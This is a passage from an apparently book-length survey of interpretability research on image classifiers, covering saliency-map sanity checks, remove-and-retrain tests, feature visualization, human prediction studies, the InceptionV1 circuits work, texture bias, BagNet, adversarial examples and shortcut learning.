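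Yona and Greenfeld judged their example maps by eye, but the examples are enough to show that Guided BackProp's maps sometimes depend on the network. They still agreed that nobody should use a method whose output does not depend on the model, and concluded that the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones. A user with an ordinary photograph therefore can't easily tell whether a clean outline around a bird comes from the network or from the photograph itself. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the test to networks that locate objects, and the explanations for one of them, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

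### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to check a heat map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and see how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed why this can mislead. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the original network, not because information was lost.

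Their test, remove-and-retrain, therefore has an extra step:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the heat map under test.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the damaged images and average their accuracy.

The better a heat map is at finding the pixels a network can use, the more accuracy falls when those pixels are removed. Removing the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided BackProp lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random, across three collections of photographs and at every level of removal. None of these methods did better than an edge filter either.

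| Method | Heat map after the weights become random | Damage compared with removing random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Less |
| Guided BackProp | Stays the same | Less |
| Integrated Gradients | Values change, outline stays | Less |
| GradCAM | Changes | Not in the original test |
| Guided GradCAM | Stays the same | Not in the original test |

The plain gradient passed the first test but did worse than chance in the second, so a heat map can depend on the network and still be a poor guide to which pixels carry the information.

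Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than chance. Both compute 15 maps from noisy copies of the same image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The older SmoothGrad averages the raw values and did worse than chance. Averaging raw values can hide a pixel whose gradient changes sign, since +2 and −2 average to 0, while their squares average to 4. But squaring a single map brought only small gains, and Hooker and colleagues left the success of the two methods largely unexplained. They noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

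*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. With Integrated Gradients or Guided BackProp, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone, while GradCAM did well. The paper's own method did slightly worse than GradCAM, but smoothing its maps closed the gap.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) explains how a heat map's score can improve while the map loses information about the network. Suppose an image has two random black-or-white pixels and its label is the colour of the first. A network's heat map might mark either pixel as important. If it marks the second, a network retrained without that pixel can still get every label right by using the first. If every heat map is then replaced with one that always marks the first pixel,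 the new map gets the best possible score, even though it is the same for every network and so contains no information about any of them.

In the version they presented at a 2026 workshop, Song and his co-authors also showed that the shape of the removed area strongly affects accuracy. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same total area. Blurring a heat map cannot add information about the network, but it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons. The apparent advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore come partly from the compact shapes they mark. Shape is a less convincing explanation for the plain gradient's poor result, because it also did worse than scattered random pixels. But removing pixels along the edge of a bird leaves a gap that still traces the bird,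 and a retrained network might learn from that gap.

After more than a decade, researchers have no agreed measure of whether a heat map is right, but they continue to develop new heat-map methods. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) offer one for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which are image networks with the same basic design as language models. They also found that Integrated Gradients, which did worse than random pixels in 2018, was the most faithful of the options they compared for measuring how concepts in one layer influence concepts in another. Heat maps have had practical successes, including exposing a classifier that relied on a watermark, but those came from people checking a suspicious map against the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that the debate over whether attention weights explain a language model's output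 echoes the earlier one over saliency maps.

### Generating an image for a neuron

Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and trains the image instead. Simonyan and his co-authors searched for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from a blank image, computes the gradient, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the total, and repeats.

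A neuron that takes a weighted sum of two pixels, 3x₁ + x₂, shows why a penalty is necessary. Without one, the search keeps making both pixels brighter. With λ = 0.5, the best image is (3, 1), which matches the neuron's weights. In a deep network, limiting brightness is not enough. Many images activate a neuron strongly, and most look like noise to a person, for the same reason that adversarial examples exist.

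Later methods therefore added constraints that favour recognisable pictures. DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka introduced at Google in 2015, favoured images whose neighbouring pixels have similar colours. It could also start from a photograph and exaggerate whatever a layer detected in it. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, refined the method on InceptionV1. The software shifts and rotates the image slightly during the search, which suppresses patterns that work only at one exact alignment of pixels. It can also reward variety to produce several different images for a single neuron.

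The generated images were striking, but the constraints made them hard to interpret. If the software favours natural-looking images, some of that natural look comes from the software rather than the neuron.

### Predicting which photograph a neuron prefers

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether generated images help people predict what a neuron will do. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron in InceptionV1 and nine that do the opposite. They then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activates the neuron. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

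Participants were right 82% of the time with images from the 2017 method and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. They also answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. The samples were small, with 10 people in this experiment and 23 in a second one, but the gap was wider in the second, at 91% with photographs and 72% with generated images. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did not do significantly better on neurons that Olah and his co-authors had picked as especially clear than on random ones, so hand-picking was not the main problem.

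The generated images clearly carry information, since people who saw no examples performed close to chance. But the experiment counts against the stronger claim that these images show what a neuron responds to more precisely than photographs do. Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. This is a good answer if the goal is prediction, but a weaker one if the goal is understanding. If every photograph that activates a neuron shows a dog on grass, the photographs can't reveal whether the neuron needs the dog or the grass, while a generated image of fur alone would suggest that it needs the dog. The test doesn't measure this advantage, because its new photographs will usually contain both.

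### Nine networks and 130,000 answers

Using the same task to compare networks provides the best evidence on whether image classifiers became easier to understand as they improved. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The oldest and smallest, InceptionV1, had 6.8 million weights, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million. Some had learned from about a million labelled photographs and others from 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

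When shown photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every network. No newer network was easier to predict than InceptionV1, and the latest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse, though most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The nine networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to predict.

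The 80% score measures an easy case, because the two new photographs come from the extreme ends of the neuron's range. Szegedy's rows of top-ranked pictures had the same limitation. The researchers repeated the task on two networks with less extreme photographs, starting with ones that activate the neuron more than 99% of the others do. Performance dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were generated images. The neurons that people predicted well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted well in this harder version.

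Even a perfect score would only show what a neuron responds to, which is level 1. The task also treats each neuron as the unit of meaning, so a network that stored clear concepts in combinations of neurons would score badly.

Generated images did worse than photographs in every network where the researchers tested both. They did not test generated images on the vision transformers, for which no accepted method of generating them existed. Generated images worked much better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the idea that adversarial patterns interfere with the search, but photographs still did better. *Don't trust your eyes*, also from 2023, by Robert Geirhos and others, raised a more basic problem. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, it demonstrated that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable and can mislead.

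Photographs have problems of their own. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that choosing every image above some cut-off yields many that barely clear it, so a small change in the cut-off can change what the feature seems to mean. They propose drawing images from a distribution without a cut-off:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β·s(x))

Here p(x) is how common an image is in the natural world, s(x) is how strongly it activates the feature, and β sets the balance between the two. With β = 0.5, an image of strength 4 gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of an equally common image of strength 0. An image generator then produces samples from q. In a two-dimensional toy example, q stayed closer to the natural distribution than a cut-off with the same average strength. The paper also applies the method to DINOv3, a recent vision model. Staying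 close to natural images should help with the artefacts of older methods, but Borowski's task would show whether people predict better from the results.

### 835 networks scored without people

Testing every neuron in InceptionV1 with crowd workers would take more than 200,000 answers and cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the workers with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each new photograph q, it calculates Δ(q), the average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated chance of a correct choice is

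p = σ(α[Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)])

where q₊ is the photograph that activates the neuron, q₋ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The constant α adjusts the program's confidence to match human scores. Suppose q₊ has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, so that Δ(q₊) = 0.3, and q₋ has 0.35 and 0.45, so that Δ(q₋) = −0.1. With α at 5, p = σ(2) = 0.88. A neuron's score is the average over 20 such pairs.

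The scores correlate at 0.80 with human results for single neurons, which is close to the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human data. To test whether the scores could predict new results, the researchers chose the neurons that the program rated easiest and hardest in two networks, and 236 new participants did much better on the easy ones.

They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst neurons, since the best ones scored about equally well in every network. Wider layers scored higher, as the superposition hypothesis would predict if having more neurons reduces the need for features to share them. However, sparse autoencoders, which should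 undo the sharing, did not systematically improve on the original neurons in an exploratory trial.

These results go against Olah's theory that stronger models form crisper concepts, at least over the range from InceptionV1 onwards. They could still fit his guess that concepts become alien once models exceed human performance. Network Dissection had suggested that stronger models were more interpretable, but it did not test whether people could predict a neuron's activity. By 2026 there was also a claim that newer architectures are easier to interpret.

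The decline may reflect how the score works as much as any change in the networks. When Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through training, its score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data and then fell as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for the colour blue, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A neuron that detects a subtle shape may have as definite a meaning as one that detects blue, but get a lower score because its responses are harder to predict.

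InceptionV1, the optimists' best example, is by this measure the easiest of the 835 networks to read. Researchers developed feature visualization largely on this network and chose it for their most detailed reverse-engineering, so their success is likely to overstate how well the same methods would work on a typical image classifier, let alone on a language model. The gap between networks is modest, since even the lowest-ranked ones average about 0.80.

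## Reverse-engineering InceptionV1, 2018 to 2021

The images that researchers generated for single neurons were useful as labels because each weight above the first layer connects two neurons, and researchers can't tell what it does without knowing what both neurons respond to. In 2018 Chris Olah began labelling InceptionV1's neurons with generated images, much as a programmer gives variables readable names, and then examining the weights between them.

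Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and Ludwig Schubert extended the work at OpenAI. In March 2020 the team began publishing it as the Circuits series in Distill, an online journal Olah had co-founded. The series became the decade's fullest explanation of a vision network.

### Three claims

*Zoom In*, the opening article, makes three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them.
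2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative. They noted that Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839. Two are still accepted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

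The first claim is compatible with Szegedy's result about random directions, since a feature may be a direction rather than a neuron, though the team mostly studied neurons. The second claim goes beyond what Network Dissection or the removal experiments had tested. In one example, a circuit for dog heads, InceptionV1 has two mirrored sets of neurons across three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The weights between the two sets are negative, so evidence for one orientation suppresses the other. Later neurons have positive weights from both sets and respond to a head facing either way. Training could have produced something much cruder, such as a neuron that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

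Unlike a row of similar pictures, an explanation like this can be tested and found wrong. If it is right, removing the neuron for right-facing heads and necks should cause errors on animals that face right. Olah reported that result in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), a set of conference slides.

### Sorting 1,056 neurons

The team began with the first five layers and sorted their 1,056 neurons into families whose members detect variations of the same thing.

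| Layer | Neurons | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Gabor filters, which detect an edge at one angle; colour contrasts |
| 2 | 64 | Edges, regardless of exact position or which side is darker |
| 3 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 | 256 | Early curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| 5 | 480 | Full curves, spirals, boundaries of objects, fur, crude heads |

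To classify a neuron, the researchers looked at its generated image, the photographs that activate it, and its strongest weights to the layers below and above. Sometimes they revised their first impression after examining the weights, which showed, for example, that a family in layer 5 that looked like another set of edge detectors combines several cues for the boundaries between objects.

One of those cues surprised the team. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a later article in the series, describes 15 neurons in layer 4 that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth pattern on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Such an unexpected finding is some evidence against the worry that researchers can only find features they already have in mind.

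The researchers wrote whole articles about some of the neurons they sorted and spent only a few minutes on others. They suspected that some of their families were real groupings, but called many others categories of convenience. In layer 5, they found many neurons that fit no family well because they seemed to be a step toward detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things.

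In his slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 80% of the 1,056 neurons in early vision, the network's first five layers, which would leave roughly 210 without a good explanation. He said that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". If about 845 of those are in early vision, the other 2,155 are among the nearly 9,000 neurons in later layers, or about 24% of them. These figures are the team's judgements of its own understanding, and nobody outside the team scored them.

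### Ten curve detectors

The team wanted at least one case strong enough to persuade sceptics. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten neurons in layer 5 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. The paper separated four claims that people often conflate: that curves themselves activate the neurons, that many kinds of curve do so, that the neurons have no second function, and that together they respond to curves at every angle.

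For the first claim, the researchers generated images for each neuron and always got curves, even when the software rewarded variety. Photographs were harder to interpret. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, they multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight to neuron 379. The neuron's value before ReLU is essentially the sum of these products, so they show where the activity came from without the approximations of a heat map. The products traced the curves in the photographs.

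To test the second claim, the researchers drew thousands of artificial curves, a method borrowed from neuroscience. Some simple drawings raised the neurons' activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing a curve's colour or filling it in made little difference. Angles produced a weaker response than curves, and the response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. But barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile.

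The evidence for the third claim is weaker. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each picture activated neuron 379. The pictures that activated it strongly were almost always curves. Weak activations were far more common, and many came from pictures he had labelled as unrelated.

The team therefore weighted each activation by its size, so an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases counts as much as one of 5 that occurs once in ten. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. The researchers attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, because multiplying activations by weights revealed faint curves in many of the pictures. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages and could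 no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. The researchers may be right, but they were now using the network to correct the person who was supposed to check it. A second function that shows up only in weak activations would be hard to rule out this way.

The fourth claim needs a small correction, because the ten neurons leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two different angles, help fill these gaps.

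### How the weights build a curve

These neurons detect curves by combining simpler features, starting from the pixels. Gabor filters in layer 1 feed neurons that tolerate small shifts, and these feed detectors for short lines and tiny curves. Layer 4 combines those into early curve detectors, which are less precise than the final ones. The early detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but layer 5 removes this response.

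The last step checks tangents. Suppose a detector in layer 5 checks five points along an arc. At each point, it gives a weight of 0.5 to an early detector that matches the arc's direction there and −0.5 to one that faces the opposite way. It then adds a constant of −1 to the total. These numbers are invented, but the real weights have this layout. A complete curve activates a matching early detector at all five points, which gives 5 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. A broken curve that matches at three points gives 0.5. A curve bending the other way touches the arc at one point, where it activates the opposite-facing detector. This gives −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

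Connecting ten later detectors to ten early ones takes 100 grids of weights. But when the angle of the later detector changes, the pattern of its weights rotates with it, so the weights depend mostly on the difference between the two detectors' angles. Ten grids therefore describe nearly all 100. The lower layers have the same symmetry, which reduces the amount to explain across the whole circuit by a factor of about 50.

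*Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and others, describes the hand-built copy that tested this account. Olah wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, from the first edge detectors to the curve detectors, without training. The hand-built curve detectors responded much as the learned ones did to drawn curves across a range of radii and angles. They worked less well with varied colours and textures, because the program left out most of the neurons that handle those.

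The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, or roughly 0.7% of InceptionV1's 6.8 million weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah called it probably the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood. He added that researchers can replace part of the original network with a hand-written imitation. That is the right kind of test, though it falls short of Goh's standard, which applied to the whole network. The team reached level 3 for these ten neurons and for much of what lies beneath them.

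### Did the team pick easy cases?

*Curve Detectors* gives three reasons for choosing curves. They are a modest step beyond edges, which nearly everybody agreed that networks detect. Artificial curves are easy to draw, and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. The symmetry that made the circuit so compact exists because a curve can face any direction, and it is less obvious what the equivalent would be for a neuron that detects keyboards.

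The survey of early vision answers part of the objection. It grew out of Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network, and readers could click on any neuron in the first five layers to see its 50 strongest connections in each direction. Borowski's participants had also found hand-picked neurons no easier to predict than random ones. So the impression that many neurons respond to something recognisable probably did not come from selecting favourable examples.

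It matters much more at level 3. The team rebuilt one family of neurons by hand, and because they chose it for convenience, their success can't show how often the method would work. InceptionV1 was also a favourable choice of network, since its neurons are unusually easy to read. One good example is still enough to refute sceptics who held that trained weights could never contain an algorithm people can read. The figure of about 24% for the later layers is more useful for estimating how much of a network could be rebuilt this way, though even that refers mostly to what the neurons detect.

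### Does the same thing form in other networks?

Universality affects how much work it takes to reverse-engineer neural networks. If the same features recur across networks, researchers can add to a catalogue begun with InceptionV1 instead of starting again with each new model.

A strict test of whether different networks learn the same features and weights would follow the same features through several layers of several networks and check whether the weights between them match. Olah and colleagues admitted in 2020 that they had only anecdotal evidence. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as InceptionV1, and in networks trained on places instead of objects. In the 80,000 Hours interview a year later, Olah made the stronger claim that different networks were "literally learning the same weights", but said that the similarity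 fades in higher layers. Detecting dog heads doesn't help a network classify places, and a network trained on places has neurons for the angle from which a building appears.

Earlier and later work by other groups also supports the claim for curves. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested single units of an image classifier the way neuroscientists test cells. Many units responded to a particular curvature in an object's outline wherever it appeared, nearly as selectively as exemplary cells in V4, a middle area of the primate visual system. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a circuit in a vision transformer in which line detectors combine into a curve detector, which then combines with more line detectors to form a detector for a more complex curve. This is better evidence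 than a matching feature alone, because the transformer builds its curves from lines despite having a very different design.

Most of the catalogue has yet to be filled in, however. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) says that the InceptionV1 results on how networks cope with changes in size, angle or lighting are limited, and that other designs are largely unexplored. Olah's slides also mention a possible exception to universality. Some networks trained to play Atari games seemed mostly to lack meaningful features, and he listed the reason as an open question.

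The results so far fit a modest version of the third claim, in which networks trained on natural photographs learn similar low-level features and build them in similar ways. This supports the argument about language models only indirectly, because text has no edges or curves. Image classifiers and language models could both consist of features connected by interpretable weights without having any specific features in common.

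### What it cost

*Zoom In* has six authors. Four of them studied neurons and circuits, while Michael Petrov and Shan Carter mainly built software. The work on weights ran from 2018 to early 2021. If all six gave it half their time for three years, it took nine person-years, and the true figure could easily be half or double that. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons alone. By mid-2020 the project's public chat channel had more than 300 members, of whom about 20 were active and about 10 were researchers working on circuits.

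By 2021, Olah had worked on interpretability, on and off, for about seven years. He told 80,000 Hours that he had first used ideas from topology to describe how networks bend their data, but this worked only on trivial systems. He then tried compressing a layer's activations into a few dimensions, which didn't work well either. The method that did work, studying each neuron and its connections, seemed to him "almost stupidly simple" by comparison.

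Explaining a neuron in more depth takes more time, as the work on curve detectors shows. The team expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months. If that means six months of one person's work, or about 1,000 hours, each neuron took 100 hours. At that rate, all 10,000 neurons would take a million hours, or around 500 person-years.

The researchers thought this calculation was too pessimistic. They wrote that they had understood the basics of the curve family at first glance, and had spent the months on details and on techniques that others could reuse. Software could also do some of the work. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) proposed a method that removes the connections a chosen feature doesn't need, which automates making the kind of circuit diagram that Cammarata and the others had drawn by hand. The method finds the relevant weights, but someone still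 has to work out what they compute.

Scale was a larger problem for language models, the largest of which had hundreds of billions of parameters in 2021, at least two million times as many as the curve circuit. Olah was still optimistic. He expected recurring patterns to shorten the work, as symmetry had for curves, and thought society might pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough. He also hoped to find larger structures, comparable to tissues in a body. The series reported one candidate in 2021. All 30 curve-related features in one group in layer 5 were in just one of the layer's four parallel branches, according to *Distill: Branch Specialization*, in the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

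### Why the work stopped

When the series ended, about 7,000 of the 10,000 neurons still had no good explanation. The team could explain some of the steps the network takes to detect a dog's head, but not how the whole network gets from the pixels of a photograph to "beagle". In his slides, Olah challenged other researchers with the claim that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network". He also wasn't sure how to define success.

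*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars, as the project's major limitation, and notes that people recognised this at the time. *Zoom In* suggested either unfolding a network into a larger one with pure features or training networks that never mix features, but in 2020 the team could do neither.

The timing of the end had more to do with the people involved. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and, with several colleagues, helped start Anthropic to work on large models and their safety. *Curve Circuits* came out the following month, and *Visualizing Weights* (2021), which describes methods for displaying connections, followed five days later. The last articles appeared that spring. In July 2021 Distill's volunteer editors put the journal on hiatus, partly because of burnout. By the end of the year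 Olah and his new colleagues had started a second series of circuits articles, about transformers.

The burst of results up to 2021 and the scarcity of results in the next three years fit a change of priorities better than a failure of the method. Most of the small group that did the work moved to another kind of network within about a year, and nobody made a large, sustained attempt to finish InceptionV1. The slowdown is therefore little evidence of how hard the rest of the network was. It is also unclear whether another three years would have been enough to finish, because the researchers left without a working method for polysemantic neurons and met the same problem in language models.

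## Behaviour of image classifiers that looking inside did and did not predict

While Olah's team was labelling neurons in InceptionV1, other researchers were altering images and recording how image classifiers responded. Three of these studies, published between November 2018 and May 2019, changed the usual account of how the networks recognise objects without relying on knowledge of what any neuron meant.

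In the usual account, a network detects edges, combines them into parts such as wheels and windows, and recognises a car from its parts. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues called this the shape hypothesis. They listed Zeiler and Fergus's projections, which often showed parts of objects, as part of the evidence for it.

### Texture over shape

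To test the hypothesis, Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture suggest different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 of textures into 1,280 images. The original pictures came from 16 categories, and all four networks in the study had classified every one correctly. People saw each combined image for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

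The table includes only answers that matched the shape or the texture. A substantial share of answers matched neither, because some of the images were hard to recognise.

| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Olah's team found neurons in InceptionV1 that detect cars by combining detectors for windows and wheels. This is compatible with the network relying more on texture than on shape, since the team's catalogue also includes detectors for fur and other textures. But the catalogue doesn't show which features have more influence when they support different labels. Suppose an image shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and the outline adds 2 to the score for "cat" while the skin adds 3 to the score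 for "elephant". A researcher could describe both features perfectly and still not know that the network will label the image "elephant".

The bias toward texture comes largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. When they trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures, the share of answers matching shape rather than texture rose from 22% to 81%. Another ResNet-50, trained on both the repainted and original images and then fine-tuned on the originals, was slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the standard network (76.7% against 76.1%).

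### Classifying from small patches

Two members of the same group measured how far a classifier can get without any overall shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that processes each small square patch of an image separately. The score for class c is the average over all N patches:

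score_c = (1/N) Σᵢ w_c · φ(patchᵢ)

Here φ(patchᵢ) is a list of 2,048 features that the network computes from one patch, and w_c is the list of weights for class c. If four patches score 6, 1, 0 and 1 for "tench", a kind of fish, the image scores their average, 2. Rearranging the patches would not change this score.

ImageNet photographs are usually 224 pixels wide when they enter a network. Using patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses 80.5% of the time, about as often as AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels it reached 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Because BagNet adds up the scores from its patches, the researchers could see what it relied on. It often recognised a tench by fingers in front of a greenish background, since anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

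Ordinary networks might work differently from BagNet, so Brendel and Bethge tested standard classifiers for the same behaviour. They scrambled photographs into textures that kept local detail but destroyed the overall shape, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered several parts of an image, separately and together. In VGG-16, covering parts more than 30 pixels apart had nearly independent effects, as it would in BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts, so they resemble BagNet less.

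For a network like BagNet, which classifies images from 33-pixel patches, five unconnected wheels are better evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. This is very different from assembling parts into objects. BagNet shows that a classifier can do fairly well without larger structure, but it doesn't show that InceptionV1 ignores such structure. InceptionV1 does compute some larger structure, since its curve detectors respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and a 33-pixel patch would contain only a short piece of one.

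BagNet's scores also predicted which image patches mattered to other networks, and did so better than several heat-map methods, which are interpretability tools meant for this task and had full access to those networks. Brendel and Bethge tested this by covering the patches that BagNet scored as important and measuring the effect on the other networks.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are even harder to reconcile with the idea that networks recognise objects by their parts. An attacker can change every pixel of a dog photograph by a barely visible amount, and the network will confidently classify it as a cat although every part of the dog is still there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that these attacks exploit patterns that help with classification, whereas many researchers had treated the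 errors as an aberration.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a feature is useful when y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful when the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose a faint pattern measures +0.1 in every dog photograph and −0.1 in every cat photograph. It separates the two perfectly, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.2 can turn each dog's +0.1 into −0.1. A large feature such as a snout, measuring +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, would keep its sign under the same attack.

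The main experiment tested whether such fragile patterns are enough to learn from:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a different label, say "cat".
2. Change the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on a whole set of such pictures, and test it on normal photographs with correct labels.

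On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time when the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network. In a harsher version, they gave every class one fixed wrong label, so all the dogs were labelled "cat". A network that learned only from the visible parts of the images would call every normal dog a cat and get everything wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes.

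Gabriel Goh, of Olah's team, found that visible features could account for a small part of the result with random labels, but the version with fixed labels avoids this problem. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues accepted that fragile features are not the only cause of such examples. The patterns may not be completely alien to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, describes an experiment in which people guessed the computer's label for most adversarial images at rates well above chance.

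Ilyas and colleagues concluded that no explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on fragile patterns. They criticised methods that favour natural-looking explanations, because such explanations hide patterns the network uses. Feature visualization is open to this criticism. Their experiment shows that fragile patterns can support a good deal of accuracy by themselves, but not what share of a normal network's accuracy depends on them.

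### Two faults that inspection helped to find

Accuracy tests can miss a fault if the test images share the quirks of the training images. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a clear case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small source tag in a corner, which had gone unnoticed. A heat map showed that one classifier relied mainly on the tag. Cutting the tag out made the evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

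The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older method that summarises local image features statistically, although people often cite this result as a success in understanding neural networks. A deep network trained on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which repeats the analysis with newer tools, also describes the first model as a Fisher vector classifier.

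The deep network used a different shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues found by grouping thousands of heat maps by similarity. An odd cluster among the aeroplanes suggested that the network was using the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue. The researchers confirmed this by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's answers. They had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the shortcut. The grouping method did not require a description of any neuron.

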